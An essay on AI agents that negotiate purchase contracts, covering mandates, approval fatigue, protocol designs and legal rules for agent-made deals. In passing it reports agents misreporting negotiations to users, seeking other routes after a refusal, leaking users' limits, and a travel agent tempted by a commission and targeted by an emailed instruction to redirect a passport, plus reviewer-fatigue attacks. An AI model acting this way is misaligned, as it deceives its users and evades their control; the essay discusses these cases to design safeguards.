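| Clause | Opening request | Fallback | Ask the user | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for faulty sensors | $35,000 cap, no extra charge | Pay up to $500 for the cap | If the seller keeps the exclusion | Never |
| Deadline for reporting faults | 90 days | 60 days | If under 60 days | Never |
| Disputes | Court | Arbitration | Never | Never |
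| Buyer covers the seller's losses | No such clause | Limit of $20,000 | If the limit is higher | If there is no limit |

The last column is nearly empty on purpose, because every refusal loses the company deals. It suits terms that could cause losses the company could not survive or cannot estimate, such as an unlimited promise to cover the seller's losses.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), the paper behind SovereignNegotiation-Bench, tested agents with this kind of mandate. Each agent could accept offers above one threshold on its own, could never accept offers below a lower limit, and had to ask about any in between. A simple rule-based agent represented its user faithfully in 92% of scenarios, while the 17 language models did so in 6% to 75%. These were open models that mostly ran with reasoning switched off, so the leading commercial models may do better.

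In some of Liu's scenarios, the user tightened the limit halfway through, and 13% of the agreements reached after that satisfied only the old limit. A company that changes a mandate should therefore withdraw the agent's open offers and start again. Liu also put ordinary code between one model and the steps that bind the user. The code blocked any acceptance outside the mandate, which removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. Limits that a program can check belong in code, and the agent's instructions can cover the rest.

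Users also need to word a refusal carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, points out that agents look for another route when someone denies a request. If the user turns down an offer because of the exclusion, the agent may find a second seller with the same exclusion, so the user has to refuse the clause as well as the offer.

When the agent goes ahead with the deal after losing the argument over terms, it should never write that it "accepts" the seller's terms, because written acceptance can take away the user's protection under the knock-out rule.

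### Reporting what the agent accepted

Fenwick's *Building Responsible AI Agents* advises developers to build agents that pause and show the user the terms before accepting them, or at least log the accepted terms and show them to the user afterwards. The law firm is mainly concerned that online platforms may block agents whose users might not be bound by the terms. But telling the user the terms benefits the user even more than the platform. If the agent doesn't tell the buyer about the exclusion, the value of the sensor deal to the buyer falls from $2,150 to $1,000, a loss over four times as large as the gain from insisting on the cap.

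A useful report starts with the most expensive clause and what the user should do about it. For example, the seller will replace faulty sensors but won't pay for a stopped production line, so the user should buy $50 of spare sensors. The full list of accepted terms can follow. The report should arrive the same day, while the spares are still worth buying. Because some agents misreport their own negotiations, a separate program should build the list from the signed documents and messages.

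### Approvals that nobody reads

Sending every clause to a person would be simpler, but it would produce far more questions than people will read. A company that placed 200 such orders a year and approved five clauses on each would have to answer 1,000 questions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents that work with users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Users with a long record of approvals may therefore have approved actions more from habit than from trust.

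A seller could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries. In a purchase, the seller might propose nine trivial amendments to the delivery terms, followed by a tenth that removes the liability cap.

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. If a question takes $20 of someone's time, the agent should ask only when the chance that the user would change the decision, multiplied by the value of the change, exceeds $20. Asking about the arbitration clause is never worth that much. Under the mandate above, the agent would ask about liability only when the seller kept the exclusion, which would happen in about 60 of 200 orders, or fewer if some sellers accepted the $500.

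The question also has to include the information the user needs to make the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that people habitually accept dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate, and that the facts needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. A prompt that asks the buyer to approve "limitation of liability" omits that a failure would cost $100,000. A better prompt gives the expected cost and lets the user change the offer, for example by raising the $500. Amazon's Bedrock Agents already distinguish a plain confirmation from returning control so that a person can edit the details.

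*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody should approve output they benefit from. For example, a purchasing manager with a bonus for low prices should not approve an exclusion that makes the sensors cheaper.

In November 2026, the European Commission proposed rules on when AI agents must ask consumers to confirm a contract. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a maximum price, or none. If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose the payment and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer had chosen. Businesses could sensibly adopt this last requirement without waiting for a law.

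### Keeping the limits private

If the seller learns that the buyer would pay up to $780 for the cap, it will ask for $780, and the buyer will gain nothing from the trade. Liu measured this effect with the rule-based agent, which captured 70% of the available gain on average. When the agent added one sentence stating its user's limit, every agreement landed exactly at that limit and the gain fell to zero. The simulated opponents exploited a disclosed limit more aggressively than real agents usually do, but the language models disclosed theirs in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

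A mandate should specify what the agent may disclose and what it must keep private. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of a car seller who asks $15,000 but would accept $12,000. The buyer opens by asking for the lowest price the seller would take. The seller's agent may defend the asking price but must not reveal the minimum, or even that one exists.

The code that blocked unauthorised deals in Liu's test didn't stop agents from revealing their limits, because it didn't inspect messages. A company could go further and keep the limit out of the negotiating agent's instructions, so that the agent had no figure to reveal. A small separate program would store the limit and report only whether a given offer was acceptable, and it would check only a limited number of offers per deal.

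The agent can still reveal the number by how it bargains. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists the clues: how fast the agent replies, how large its concessions are, how they change over time and how many rounds it takes to settle. An agent that always offers $300 for the cap, then $400, then $500 will teach a regular supplier to wait for $500, so it helps to vary the steps.

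Payment systems can also leak a user's limits. Under Google's AP2, a user who won't be present signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later shows the relevant ones to whoever has to check them. AP2's overview puts the budget in a record for the payment companies, including the merchant's payment processor, but not for the merchant. However, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets one company play several roles, so a large merchant that processes its own payments could see the budget. It would see the budget too late to change the current price, but the information could affect the next one.

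### When both agents insist

The seller can follow the same advice and tell its agent to insist on the exclusion. Suppose the order earns the seller $2,000 before liability costs. With the cap, the deal is worth $2,930 to the buyer and $1,660 to the seller. If neither agent gives way, the buyer and seller together lose $4,590 over a clause that changes the buyer's costs by $780 and the seller's by $340.

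Agents do get stuck like this. *Sharing the Road* (2026) had language models bargain as drivers in traffic. In one example, two agents told to be fair moved towards an agreement, while two aggressive ones stayed deadlocked despite repeatedly adjusting their bids. Zhu and colleagues traced most of the deadlocks in their haggling experiment to similar behaviour, such as buyers that kept demanding a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. In Liu's test, an agent that never conceded drove the other side away in 97% of scenarios.

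The calculation above assumed that the buyer's agent would retreat. If it insists to the end, the seller still gives it the cap 60% of the time, but the other 40% of deals are lost. Insisting is then worth $1,758, almost $400 less than never raising the subject. So the mandate needs a stopping rule. After a set number of refusals, the agent should offer the $500, and if that fails, ask the user whether to take the exclusion. A supplier that deals with the agent every week will learn the rule and refuse until the agent gives up, so a buyer with other suppliers has good reason to walk away now and then.

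### Agreeing the rules in advance

Two companies that trade every week could avoid repeating this argument by signing a framework contract, which sets the rules for their later deals. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model laws, is working with UNCITRAL on model terms for such contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May 2026 that the institute had not adopted. The project runs until March 2027 and will also cover consumer contracts (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*).

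The companies would first decide which AI agents may trade under the contract. They can list particular systems, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system. The draft offers three possible consequences for a company that uses some other agent. The contract might not cover that agent's actions, so that ordinary law applies. Using the agent might be a breach. Or the company might be bound by the agent's actions and also have to compensate the other side for any loss.

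Each company must match its agent's settings to the limits in the contract, and it guarantees that it has done so. If the sensor companies agreed that no agent could accept a liability cap below $35,000, a buyer that forgot to enter that limit would itself be in breach.

The draft lets a company escape an "unexpected outcome", and the hardest choice is how to define that term. The draft offers three definitions, which lead to different results if the buyer's agent accepts arbitration contrary to the buyer's private settings.

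| An outcome is unexpected if it... | Does the buyer escape the arbitration clause? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the limits or purposes in the framework contract | No, unless the contract puts disputes beyond the agents' powers |
| was not reasonable to expect from that system and its purposes | Probably not, since sellers' forms often require arbitration |
| departs from the settings the user chose in line with the contract | Probably |

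The third definition looks best for users, and it would reverse the usual result that a private instruction doesn't protect a user against the other side. But it makes the deal less certain for the seller, which can't see the buyer's settings. A buyer could set tight limits, keep the deals that turned out well and disown the others. The first definition is the safest for two companies that don't know each other well, because both can read the limits in the same document. The draft also leaves unclear whether the buyer could drop only the clause, since it refers to the agent's actions, and the action here was accepting the whole deal.

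A company may also have to act quickly to escape an unexpected outcome. Under one version, it is bound by the outcome if it doesn't promptly tell the other side. Another version requires both sides to review the action and agree that it shouldn't count. A buyer that receives a daily report of accepted terms can object to the clause the next morning, instead of discovering it when the sensors fail six months later and it is too late.

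The draft does not settle whose standard terms prevail, so the companies would have to add their own liability clause. Agreeing on the cap would save them a combined $440 per order compared with the exclusion, so a framework contract that cost $5,000 in lawyers' time would pay for itself by the twelfth order. It would not be worth the cost for a single order, as noted in the draft. An online marketplace could spread the cost by including the rules in its contract with every trader, but the marketplace would then write the rules.

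### Redesigning the protocols

A buyer that orders once from an unfamiliar supplier depends on the commerce protocol. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman argue that market forces alone probably won't supply the missing legal infrastructure. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises their case for building it deliberately before courts improvise it. The association sells some of this infrastructure, but several designs are available.

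#### Let buyers publish terms too

The Legal Context Protocol has a place only for the seller's terms. Adding a second file for the buyer's terms would be technically easy. The seller's agent would then find the buyer's liability clause before taking the order, and there would again be two forms to which the knock-out rule could apply.

The drawback is that every seller might have to deal with thousands of buyers' forms. The IEEE standard for personal privacy terms, known as MyTerms, avoids this by limiting which terms individuals can choose. According to IEEE (2025), they pick from a roster of standard agreements that an independent, non-business body keeps, much as artists pick a Creative Commons licence. The company must accept one of the agreements the individual offers, and the standard leaves out negotiation, according to IEEE (2026). Both sides sign and keep matching records.

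Sellers would resist because their own terms now apply whenever a buyer goes ahead with a deal. ProjectVRM (2025), which promotes MyTerms, admits that the idea "hardly seems thinkable to the status quo".

#### Use a neutral form

Both sides could instead adopt a form that neither wrote. Public bodies already draft such forms. For example, the European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* covers data sharing and cloud computing.

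The form would leave the liability cap blank for the agents to fill in. Filling it in is much easier than comparing two sets of small print. A wide range of caps works for the sensor sale, so even two mediocre negotiators would probably agree on a good one.

Somebody has to pay for drafting the neutral form and keeping it up to date, and industry groups would lobby whoever did. Companies whose own forms already govern their deals would oppose it most strongly, since they would gain nothing from it.

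#### Flag conflicts before payment

A protocol could compare the important clauses and stop the payment if they conflict. AP2 could support this because developers can define a new kind of limit if they specify its format and how to check it. The merchant's software must test the purchase against every limit it receives and return an error if any check fails. A limit such as "seller liable for at least $35,000" could halt the sensor order before any money moved.

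Flagging a liability cap works only if the seller states the cap accurately in a field that software can read. The seller's own code does the checking, so the answer could be false, but a false answer would leave evidence. Flags also cause delays, and users could tire of them as they do of other prompts, so agents should flag only a few clauses that could cost users a lot of money.

Merchants and payment companies would object to anything that interrupts a sale, but the interruption costs little for a buyer whose agent would otherwise stay silent. Even if half the flagged deals collapsed and the rest went ahead with the exclusion, the average deal would be worth $1,075 to a buyer that now knew to keep spare stock, compared with $1,000 to one that didn't know.

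#### Have software check every step

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes the strictest design. The parties write their contract in a formal language, and the agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with every clause of the contract, whatever the outside world does in response. A small program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the action doesn't go ahead and the agent gets an error message.

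In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model that both sides chose in advance. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. The model then rates it 5, below the minimum. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock can enforce these limits without detecting the bribe or the trick. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency the €300 it was holding. If the agent doesn't prove this within 30 days, the family gets the money back.

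Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold even if the agent is malicious, as long as the contract describes the tools accurately. But the Airlock enforces bad clauses too. If a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match, an agent can book a useless trip without breaking any rule. A party can also slip in a clause that favours itself, and agents may fail to find a proof in time. The researchers leave practical evaluation to later work, so the resources each deal would require are unknown.

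In the sensor sale, the Airlock could enforce the buyer's mandate by blocking any order over $20,000 or any acceptance without a $35,000 cap in the structured terms. It could also hold the payment until the warehouse confirmed delivery. It is much less suited to enforcing the liability promise, which may fall due months later. To guarantee the liability payment, the seller would have to leave $35,000 with the Airlock. At 6% interest, a year's deposit would cost $2,100, nearly five times the $440 that the cap saves the two companies.

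Agent providers would have to let their agents run in someone else's environment, and providers that earn commissions could no longer steer users towards partners. Sellers that rely on vague promises such as "reasonable compensation" would have to replace them with terms a program can check.

For ordinary orders, the neutral form with a blank for the cap, plus a flag whenever a seller departs from it, looks like the best trade-off. Users would then get no questions about most purchases, so they might read the few they did get. Large buyers could require this of their suppliers now, but shoppers don't have the leverage to require it of a retailer.

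## Choosing legal defaults that protect users

Shoppers can't force a retailer to use a neutral form, but a court can refuse to enforce the retailer's terms, and a legislature can change what happens when nobody objects to them. Existing law does both to some extent, but it protects consumers much better than businesses, and most of it predates software that accepts terms.

### Undoing an error

Section 10 of UETA lets individuals undo some of the mistakes they make when dealing with someone else's software. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one state's version. Suppose a hobbyist means to buy 4 sensors from the seller's automated shop but types 40. The hobbyist can escape the order if the shop gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, such as a confirmation screen. On discovering the mistake, the hobbyist also has to:

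- tell the seller promptly that the order was a mistake;
- take reasonable steps to return the sensors, or destroy them if the seller asks;
- have had no use or other benefit from them.

The seller can't remove this right in its standard terms. UETA's drafters wanted businesses to add confirmation screens, and a seller that could disclaim the right in its small print would have little reason to add them.

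The right protects the hobbyist less well when an AI agent places the order. It covers only errors "made by the individual", and the official comment leaves software errors mostly to the ordinary law of mistake. If the hobbyist asked for 4 sensors and the agent ordered 40, section 10 probably doesn't help. If the hobbyist typed 40 into the agent, the error was human, but the seller can reply that its shop displayed a confirmation screen and the agent clicked it, which protects the seller even though the hobbyist never saw the screen.

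Two companies can use a different part of section 10 if they agree on a procedure for detecting errors. Suppose the sensor companies had agreed to read every quantity back, and the order for 400 reached the seller as 4,000. If the seller skipped the read-back, and it would have caught the change, the buyer could avoid the larger order. This doesn't help with the liability exclusion, because it reached the buyer exactly as the seller sent it.

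### Terms that courts refuse to enforce

American courts can strike out a term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair when the parties made the contract. They usually look for both an unfair process, such as a hidden clause or no real choice, and an unfair result. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller's exclusion of liability for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, but an exclusion of liability for commercial losses is not. Someone hurt because a household gas sensor failed would therefore have a much better case than a company whose production line stopped.

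Section 211 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, sets another limit. People who agree to a standard form generally accept all of it, whether or not they read it. But a term is excluded if the other side has reason to believe they would have refused the deal had they known it was there. Under the official comment, the other side may have reason to believe this if the term is bizarre or oppressive, contradicts something the parties specifically agreed, or defeats the main purpose of the deal. Courts have applied this "reasonable expectations" limit mainly to insurance policies, and many states have never adopted it.

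The sensor buyer could argue that its own form, which demanded full liability, gave the seller reason to expect a refusal. But liability exclusions are common, and the buyer's mandate might undermine the argument. If the mandate told the agent never to walk away over liability, the buyer would have bought the sensors anyway. The seller couldn't see the instruction during the negotiation, but its lawyers would show it to the judge.

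EU law gives consumers stronger protection. Under the 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive lists some limits on liability for faulty goods and some compulsory arbitration clauses as potentially unfair, so a court could find both of the sensor seller's clauses unfair in a sale to a hobbyist. Courts normally remove an unfair term instead of rewriting it, so a seller whose liability limit is unfair may end up with no limit.

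An agent that bargains could put this protection in doubt, because the directive covers only terms the parties did not individually negotiate. A retailer's agent might offer every shopper's agent a token choice between two liability clauses, and the retailer could then argue that the parties had negotiated the chosen clause. The retailer would have to prove this, and a court would probably want more evidence than a log of two agents exchanging standard clauses.

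EU shoppers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This helps if an agent buys the wrong kettle, but not if it accepts a clause that matters only when the kettle fails six months later.

The directive doesn't protect companies, but Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 does. A seller using its own standard terms can limit its liability for defective goods only as far as is reasonable. In *George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds* (1983), which applied an earlier version of this test, farmers paid about £200 for cabbage seed and lost more than £61,000 when the crop proved useless. The seller's terms limited its liability to replacing the seed or refunding the price. The House of Lords refused to enforce the limit, partly because the seller could have insured against such claims without raising its prices much.

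So an English sensor buyer could still challenge the exclusion even if the seller's terms arrived last. Its case would be weaker than the farmers', because it lost five times what it had paid and they lost about 300 times. A court would also ask whether the buyer could have bought sensors elsewhere without the exclusion. The act does not cover most international sales.

### The European Law Institute's model rules

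Most of this law concerns the bargain between buyer and seller and has little to do with the company that supplied the agent. In April 2025, members of the European Law Institute adopted the *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which cover both that bargain and the consumer's relationship with the agent's supplier (ELI, 2025). The rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

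ELI (2025) outlined the main provisions in its report on a webinar that June. Under article 6, the supplier of a digital assistant must let consumers confirm a contract beforehand or object to it, or let them opt out entirely. Article 12 requires the supplier to disclose conflicts of interest, and article 15 requires it to warn users if it learns that a trading partner is problematic.

Article 22, on attribution, limits how far an assistant's acts count as the consumer's if the assistant departs from what one could reasonably expect. Like article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, it is better suited to malfunctions, such as paying $500 for a $50 sensor, than to cases where the assistant concedes a common clause without telling the consumer. Article 6 could prevent this, but only if the confirmation message mentions the clause.

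At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University worried that traders could be treated unfairly when an assistant behaves unpredictably. A shop might ship the goods and then lose the sale because of software it did not choose or control. Tang also thought some liability provisions might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some obligations were too rigid.

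In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, Twigg-Flesner (2025) recommends the rules as a template for UK law. He helped draft them, so his support is unsurprising. Tang's concern about traders is reasonable, but it mainly affects who should compensate the shop. The provider is usually a better candidate than the shopper because it can test and correct the agent.

### What regulators expect of agent providers

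The European Commission took a similar approach to user control in November 2026, when it proposed letting consumers choose which contracts their agents must confirm with them. Four months earlier, *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) had described several gaps in EU law. Busch, who also helped draft the ELI rules, wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose corporate members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

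EU law requires online shoppers to acknowledge explicitly, for example by clicking a "buy now" button, that they must pay, and it is unclear whether an agent can do that for them. When an agent buys through a commerce protocol, there is no button or prominent notice. Busch suggests considering technical equivalents, such as a channel for software to cancel a purchase. He also raises the idea of "loyalty by design" duties to stop agent providers from steering purchases towards their own products or paying partners. EU consumer law offers little guidance on whether the consumer, the provider or the trader pays when an agent does something unexpected.

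British regulators have relied on existing law. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers. Under the guidance, a business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. A service whose agent searches for deals must also disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers.

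Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said it expects suppliers of personal agents to explain an agent's risks and limits, both at sign-up and during use, and to make it easy to control how much the agent does alone. It also expects their terms to match their marketing and not to surprise consumers about "where responsibility lies if something goes wrong". Meta had already changed its terms after several weeks of talks with the CMA, which described the new ones as fairer.

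That last requirement could restrict the disclaimers that agent providers use. A provider that advertises its agent as able to handle all of a user's shopping will struggle to justify a clause making the user responsible for every mistake. The CMA can also enforce its views. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA imposed more than £11.8 million in fines between April and October 2026 and ordered over £2.3 million in redress.

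The CMA works with the UK's financial, communications and data-protection regulators on agents through a joint forum, the DRCF. On 16 November, its members told ministers in a joint letter what they expect of firms launching personal agents (DRCF, 2026). A week later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its own expectations for financial services. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

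The most important official decision in the United States so far is probably the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity, which made it harder for a shop to use the federal hacking law against shopping agents. The court didn't decide who is responsible for what an agent agrees to. American users still depend mainly on state contract law and on general bans on unfair or deceptive business practices.

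### Five possible rules for deals between agents

The regulators' duties apply mainly to consumer products, so they would do little to protect the sensor buyer. A legislature that wanted to protect businesses too would need a rule for the deal itself, and it could choose from at least five.

| Rule | Who bears the $100,000 loss | Likely effect on the $50 price |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's published terms bind | Buyer, apart from new sensors | None |
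| Conflicting terms cancel out | Seller, if it had reason to foresee the loss | Up $1.50 |
| The fairer form wins | Probably the seller | Up $1.50, or $0.85 if the seller switches to a $35,000 cap |
| Unusual terms need the user's approval | Seller, if the exclusion counts as unusual and the loss was foreseeable | None if buyers approve the exclusion; up $1.50 if they refuse |
| The agent provider answers for silent concessions | Provider for about $60,000, buyer for the rest | None, but the agent costs more |

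The $1.50 covers the seller's expected cost of $600 when it is fully liable and tests the batch. Even after paying the $1.50, the buyer is $1,400 better off on average than with an exclusion it doesn't know about.

Parties can override most default rules by agreement. If a waiver in the standard terms were enough to remove a protective rule, the seller would add one and the buyer's agent would probably accept it. A protective rule therefore has to restrict how users waive it, for example by requiring them to make that decision separately from the purchase.

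#### The seller's published terms bind

Purchases through the Legal Context Protocol already nearly follow this rule. The rule is easy to apply and predictable, because both agents can find the terms before payment and nobody has to work out whose form arrived last. The seller gains most, but the buyer may also do reasonably well if its agent compares suppliers' clauses as well as their prices.

If few agents do that, sellers have no reason to make their standard terms less harsh. A seller could also learn which agents never object, then give those agents the exclusion and offer the cap to the rest. The agents that objected would no longer protect the others, and the informed-minority argument would fail. A legislature could limit this by requiring sellers to publish one version of their terms for all comparable buyers, although large customers would want to keep their negotiated terms.

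#### Conflicting terms cancel out

Under a knock-out rule, the sensor buyer recovers its foreseeable loss. A seller can avoid the rule by using an ordering system with no place for buyers' terms, or by getting its own terms signed in advance, as Panasonic did.

A statute could weaken the first tactic by providing that a limit the buyer's agent sends with an order counts as a competing term, even if the seller's software ignores it. Sellers would object that they can't comply with messages their systems don't read. But those systems could easily read a few standard fields, so the statute could cover only those and exclude thirty-page attachments. Shoppers would also benefit if their agents sent such limits automatically.

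The court still has to replace the cancelled clauses. Normally it would use the code's rule on foreseeable loss, but it could instead try to work out what these companies would have agreed to. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested whether AI could help with this. They removed negotiated terms from real contracts and asked people and language models to predict them. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88% of the time. The models were almost perfect on commercially normal terms, but their accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen something unusual.

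These results are impressive, but a court should hesitate to apply them to conflicting forms. Arbel and Hoffman limit their argument to cases where the parties did not deliberately disagree, and the two sensor forms contradict each other on liability. A model that predicts what is normal may also recommend a liability exclusion just because sellers often write one, which would bind the buyer to the clause the court had just removed.

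#### The fairer form wins

Goldberg's best-shot rule helps the sensor buyer. The buyer's form would probably beat the seller's exclusion, so the seller has a reason to write the cap. A shopper has no form of their own, but a legislature could let the court compare the seller's form with a public model form.

The rule works well only if lawyers can learn from published decisions which clauses count as fair. A seller could prevent that by adding an arbitration clause to an otherwise generous form. A hearing may also cost too much to be worthwhile when the whole order was worth $20,000.

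#### Unusual terms need the user's approval

English courts already require special notice of some clauses. In *Interfoto v Stiletto* (1987), an advertising agency borrowed 47 photographic transparencies from a picture library and returned them late. The library's delivery note charged £5 a day for each transparency, which came to £3,783.50. The Court of Appeal refused to enforce the charge and awarded a reasonable fee instead, because the library had not done enough to draw attention to such an onerous clause.

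Notifying an AI agent could satisfy that principle without the user learning anything, so the new rule would require approval from a person. If a buyer approved the exclusion but learned from the approval request that it needed spare stock, its expected cost would fall from $2,000 to $850, and the sensor price wouldn't have to rise.

The word "unusual" would leave out arbitration clauses and liability exclusions, because they are common. If every seller adopted a harmful clause, it would stop being unusual, and users would lose their protection just when they could no longer find a seller without the clause. A short statutory list of clauses that can cause large losses would work better. Sellers could still overwhelm users with approval requests or put ten clauses behind one button, and users could tell their agents to approve everything. The law would have to require a separate question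 about each listed clause, with the likely consequence stated in plain words.

#### The agent provider answers for silent concessions

A person who buys goods on a company's behalf generally has to tell the company about facts it would want to know. Software can't owe a legal duty, so the law could place this one on the software's provider. The seller's exclusion would still bind the buyer, but the buyer could claim from the provider any loss caused by the agent's failure to report the exclusion.

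In the sensor sale, a buyer that knew about the exclusion would have spent $50 on spare stock and lost $40,000 instead of $100,000, so the provider would owe about $60,000. If its agent accepted the exclusion without telling the buyer in one order in ten, and 2% of orders failed, the provider would expect to pay an average of $120 an order, or 30 cents a sensor. That gives the provider a good reason to make its agent report the terms, but the seller has no more reason than before to test its sensors or rewrite its form.

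The think tank interface argues more broadly that responsibility should move to developers as agents become more autonomous. It compares agents with self-driving cars, for which British law shifts liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the car is autonomous enough. The comparison works for an agent that ignores an instruction, but less well for a clause whose cost depends on facts that only the user knows, such as how much it costs to stop a production line. The law could cap the provider's liability at the loss figure the user gave the agent, which would give users a reason to supply information the agent needs anyway.

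Providers would try to avoid paying. They could attach the full contract to every report and say they had told the user everything. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) anticipates another argument, that users take all the actions themselves and the provider only supplies access and infrastructure. A statute could rule out that argument for any agent that accepts terms without step-by-step review. It would also have to stop providers from disclaiming the duty in their own standard terms, at least for consumers. Insurance, which Stanford Law School also suggests, could cover the occasional large claim against a small provider.

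General product liability law won't give users the same protection. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software but lets individuals claim compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data. It therefore doesn't cover the sensor buyer's loss.

### The case for leaving the law alone

All five rules would add legal complexity, and existing law may be enough. UETA's drafters left most questions to ordinary contract law so that courts could deal with technologies the drafters couldn't foresee, and the statute has worked for more than 25 years. Agents are also changing quickly. Some newer models rarely misreport negotiations to their users, so a detailed statute could still be in force after the problem it addresses has gone away.

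Desai (2026) argues that engineers can often solve the problems that worry legal scholars, and that rules made for humans are the wrong starting point for software. Much modern software has a client-server design, in which one program sends requests and another decides whether to carry them out. Desai thinks such designs can control an AI agent in ways arguably stronger than the law's control of a human agent. For example, a server can reject every order above $20,000 before any money moves, whereas a court acts only after the loss.

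Liu's experiment supports Desai on this point, since ordinary code blocked nearly all of the unauthorised agreements. But someone has to decide what the server checks. A provider that earns commission has little reason to add a check that turns away its partners, and a shop has no reason to enforce a buyer's liability limit. The law may still have to give providers and shops a reason to add these checks.

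Lawmakers have less drastic options than a new code. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommended that the EU's Digital Fairness Act focus on filling gaps and simplifying existing rules. A similar approach in the United States might be to extend section 10 of UETA to errors by a consumer's own agent, while keeping the duties to give prompt notice and return the goods.

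If agents' customers gain rights to undo more deals or demand more warnings, merchants may refuse to serve them, a risk that supporters of these rights can overlook. *Consumer Agents* (Van Loo, 2026) describes how businesses have long used lawsuits and technical barriers to stifle tools that help consumers, and now use them against people who shop with AI agents. A protective rule may therefore need to limit the blocking of agents, or sellers will avoid the rule by turning agents away.

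### McCormack and Hoffman's case for legal infrastructure

McCormack and Hoffman agree that the law needs help, but they focus on the systems around the contract. McCormack was chief justice of Michigan's Supreme Court before running the American Arbitration Association. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026), they explain why the legal system is unprepared for software that makes contracts at machine speed. Their paper, *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming*, works through four situations that Hoffman (2026) expects soon.

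AAA-ICDR says the paper grew out of questions that arise when something goes wrong after a transaction and nobody can explain what the agent agreed to, on whose authority, under which terms or in which jurisdiction. McCormack and Hoffman want companies to build ways of answering those questions before disputes reach the courts.

The strongest argument for reliable records and cheap dispute resolution is that they could make existing rights worth enforcing. If a shopper loses $50 because an agent accepted a bad clause, even an excellent unfair-terms law is of little use when proving the terms costs $500. These measures would also help honest sellers, who could show that a buyer had seen and approved a clause.

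But better records don't make the terms fairer. In the sensor sale, the logs record exactly which forms the companies exchanged, but an American court applying the CISG would probably still enforce the seller's exclusion. If the association's infrastructure sends most disputes to private arbitration, courts will also have fewer chances to develop the law.

Sellers want proof of their terms that will stand up in court, and a legislature could use the demand for this infrastructure to protect users. A statute could presume that terms recorded through a protocol are authentic, but only if the protocol also lets buyers send a few terms of their own and requires the seller's system to answer them. The sensor seller would then have to choose between easy proof and an ordering system that ignores the buyer's liability clause. It might still ignore the clause, but the buyer's agent would learn that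 before it paid.
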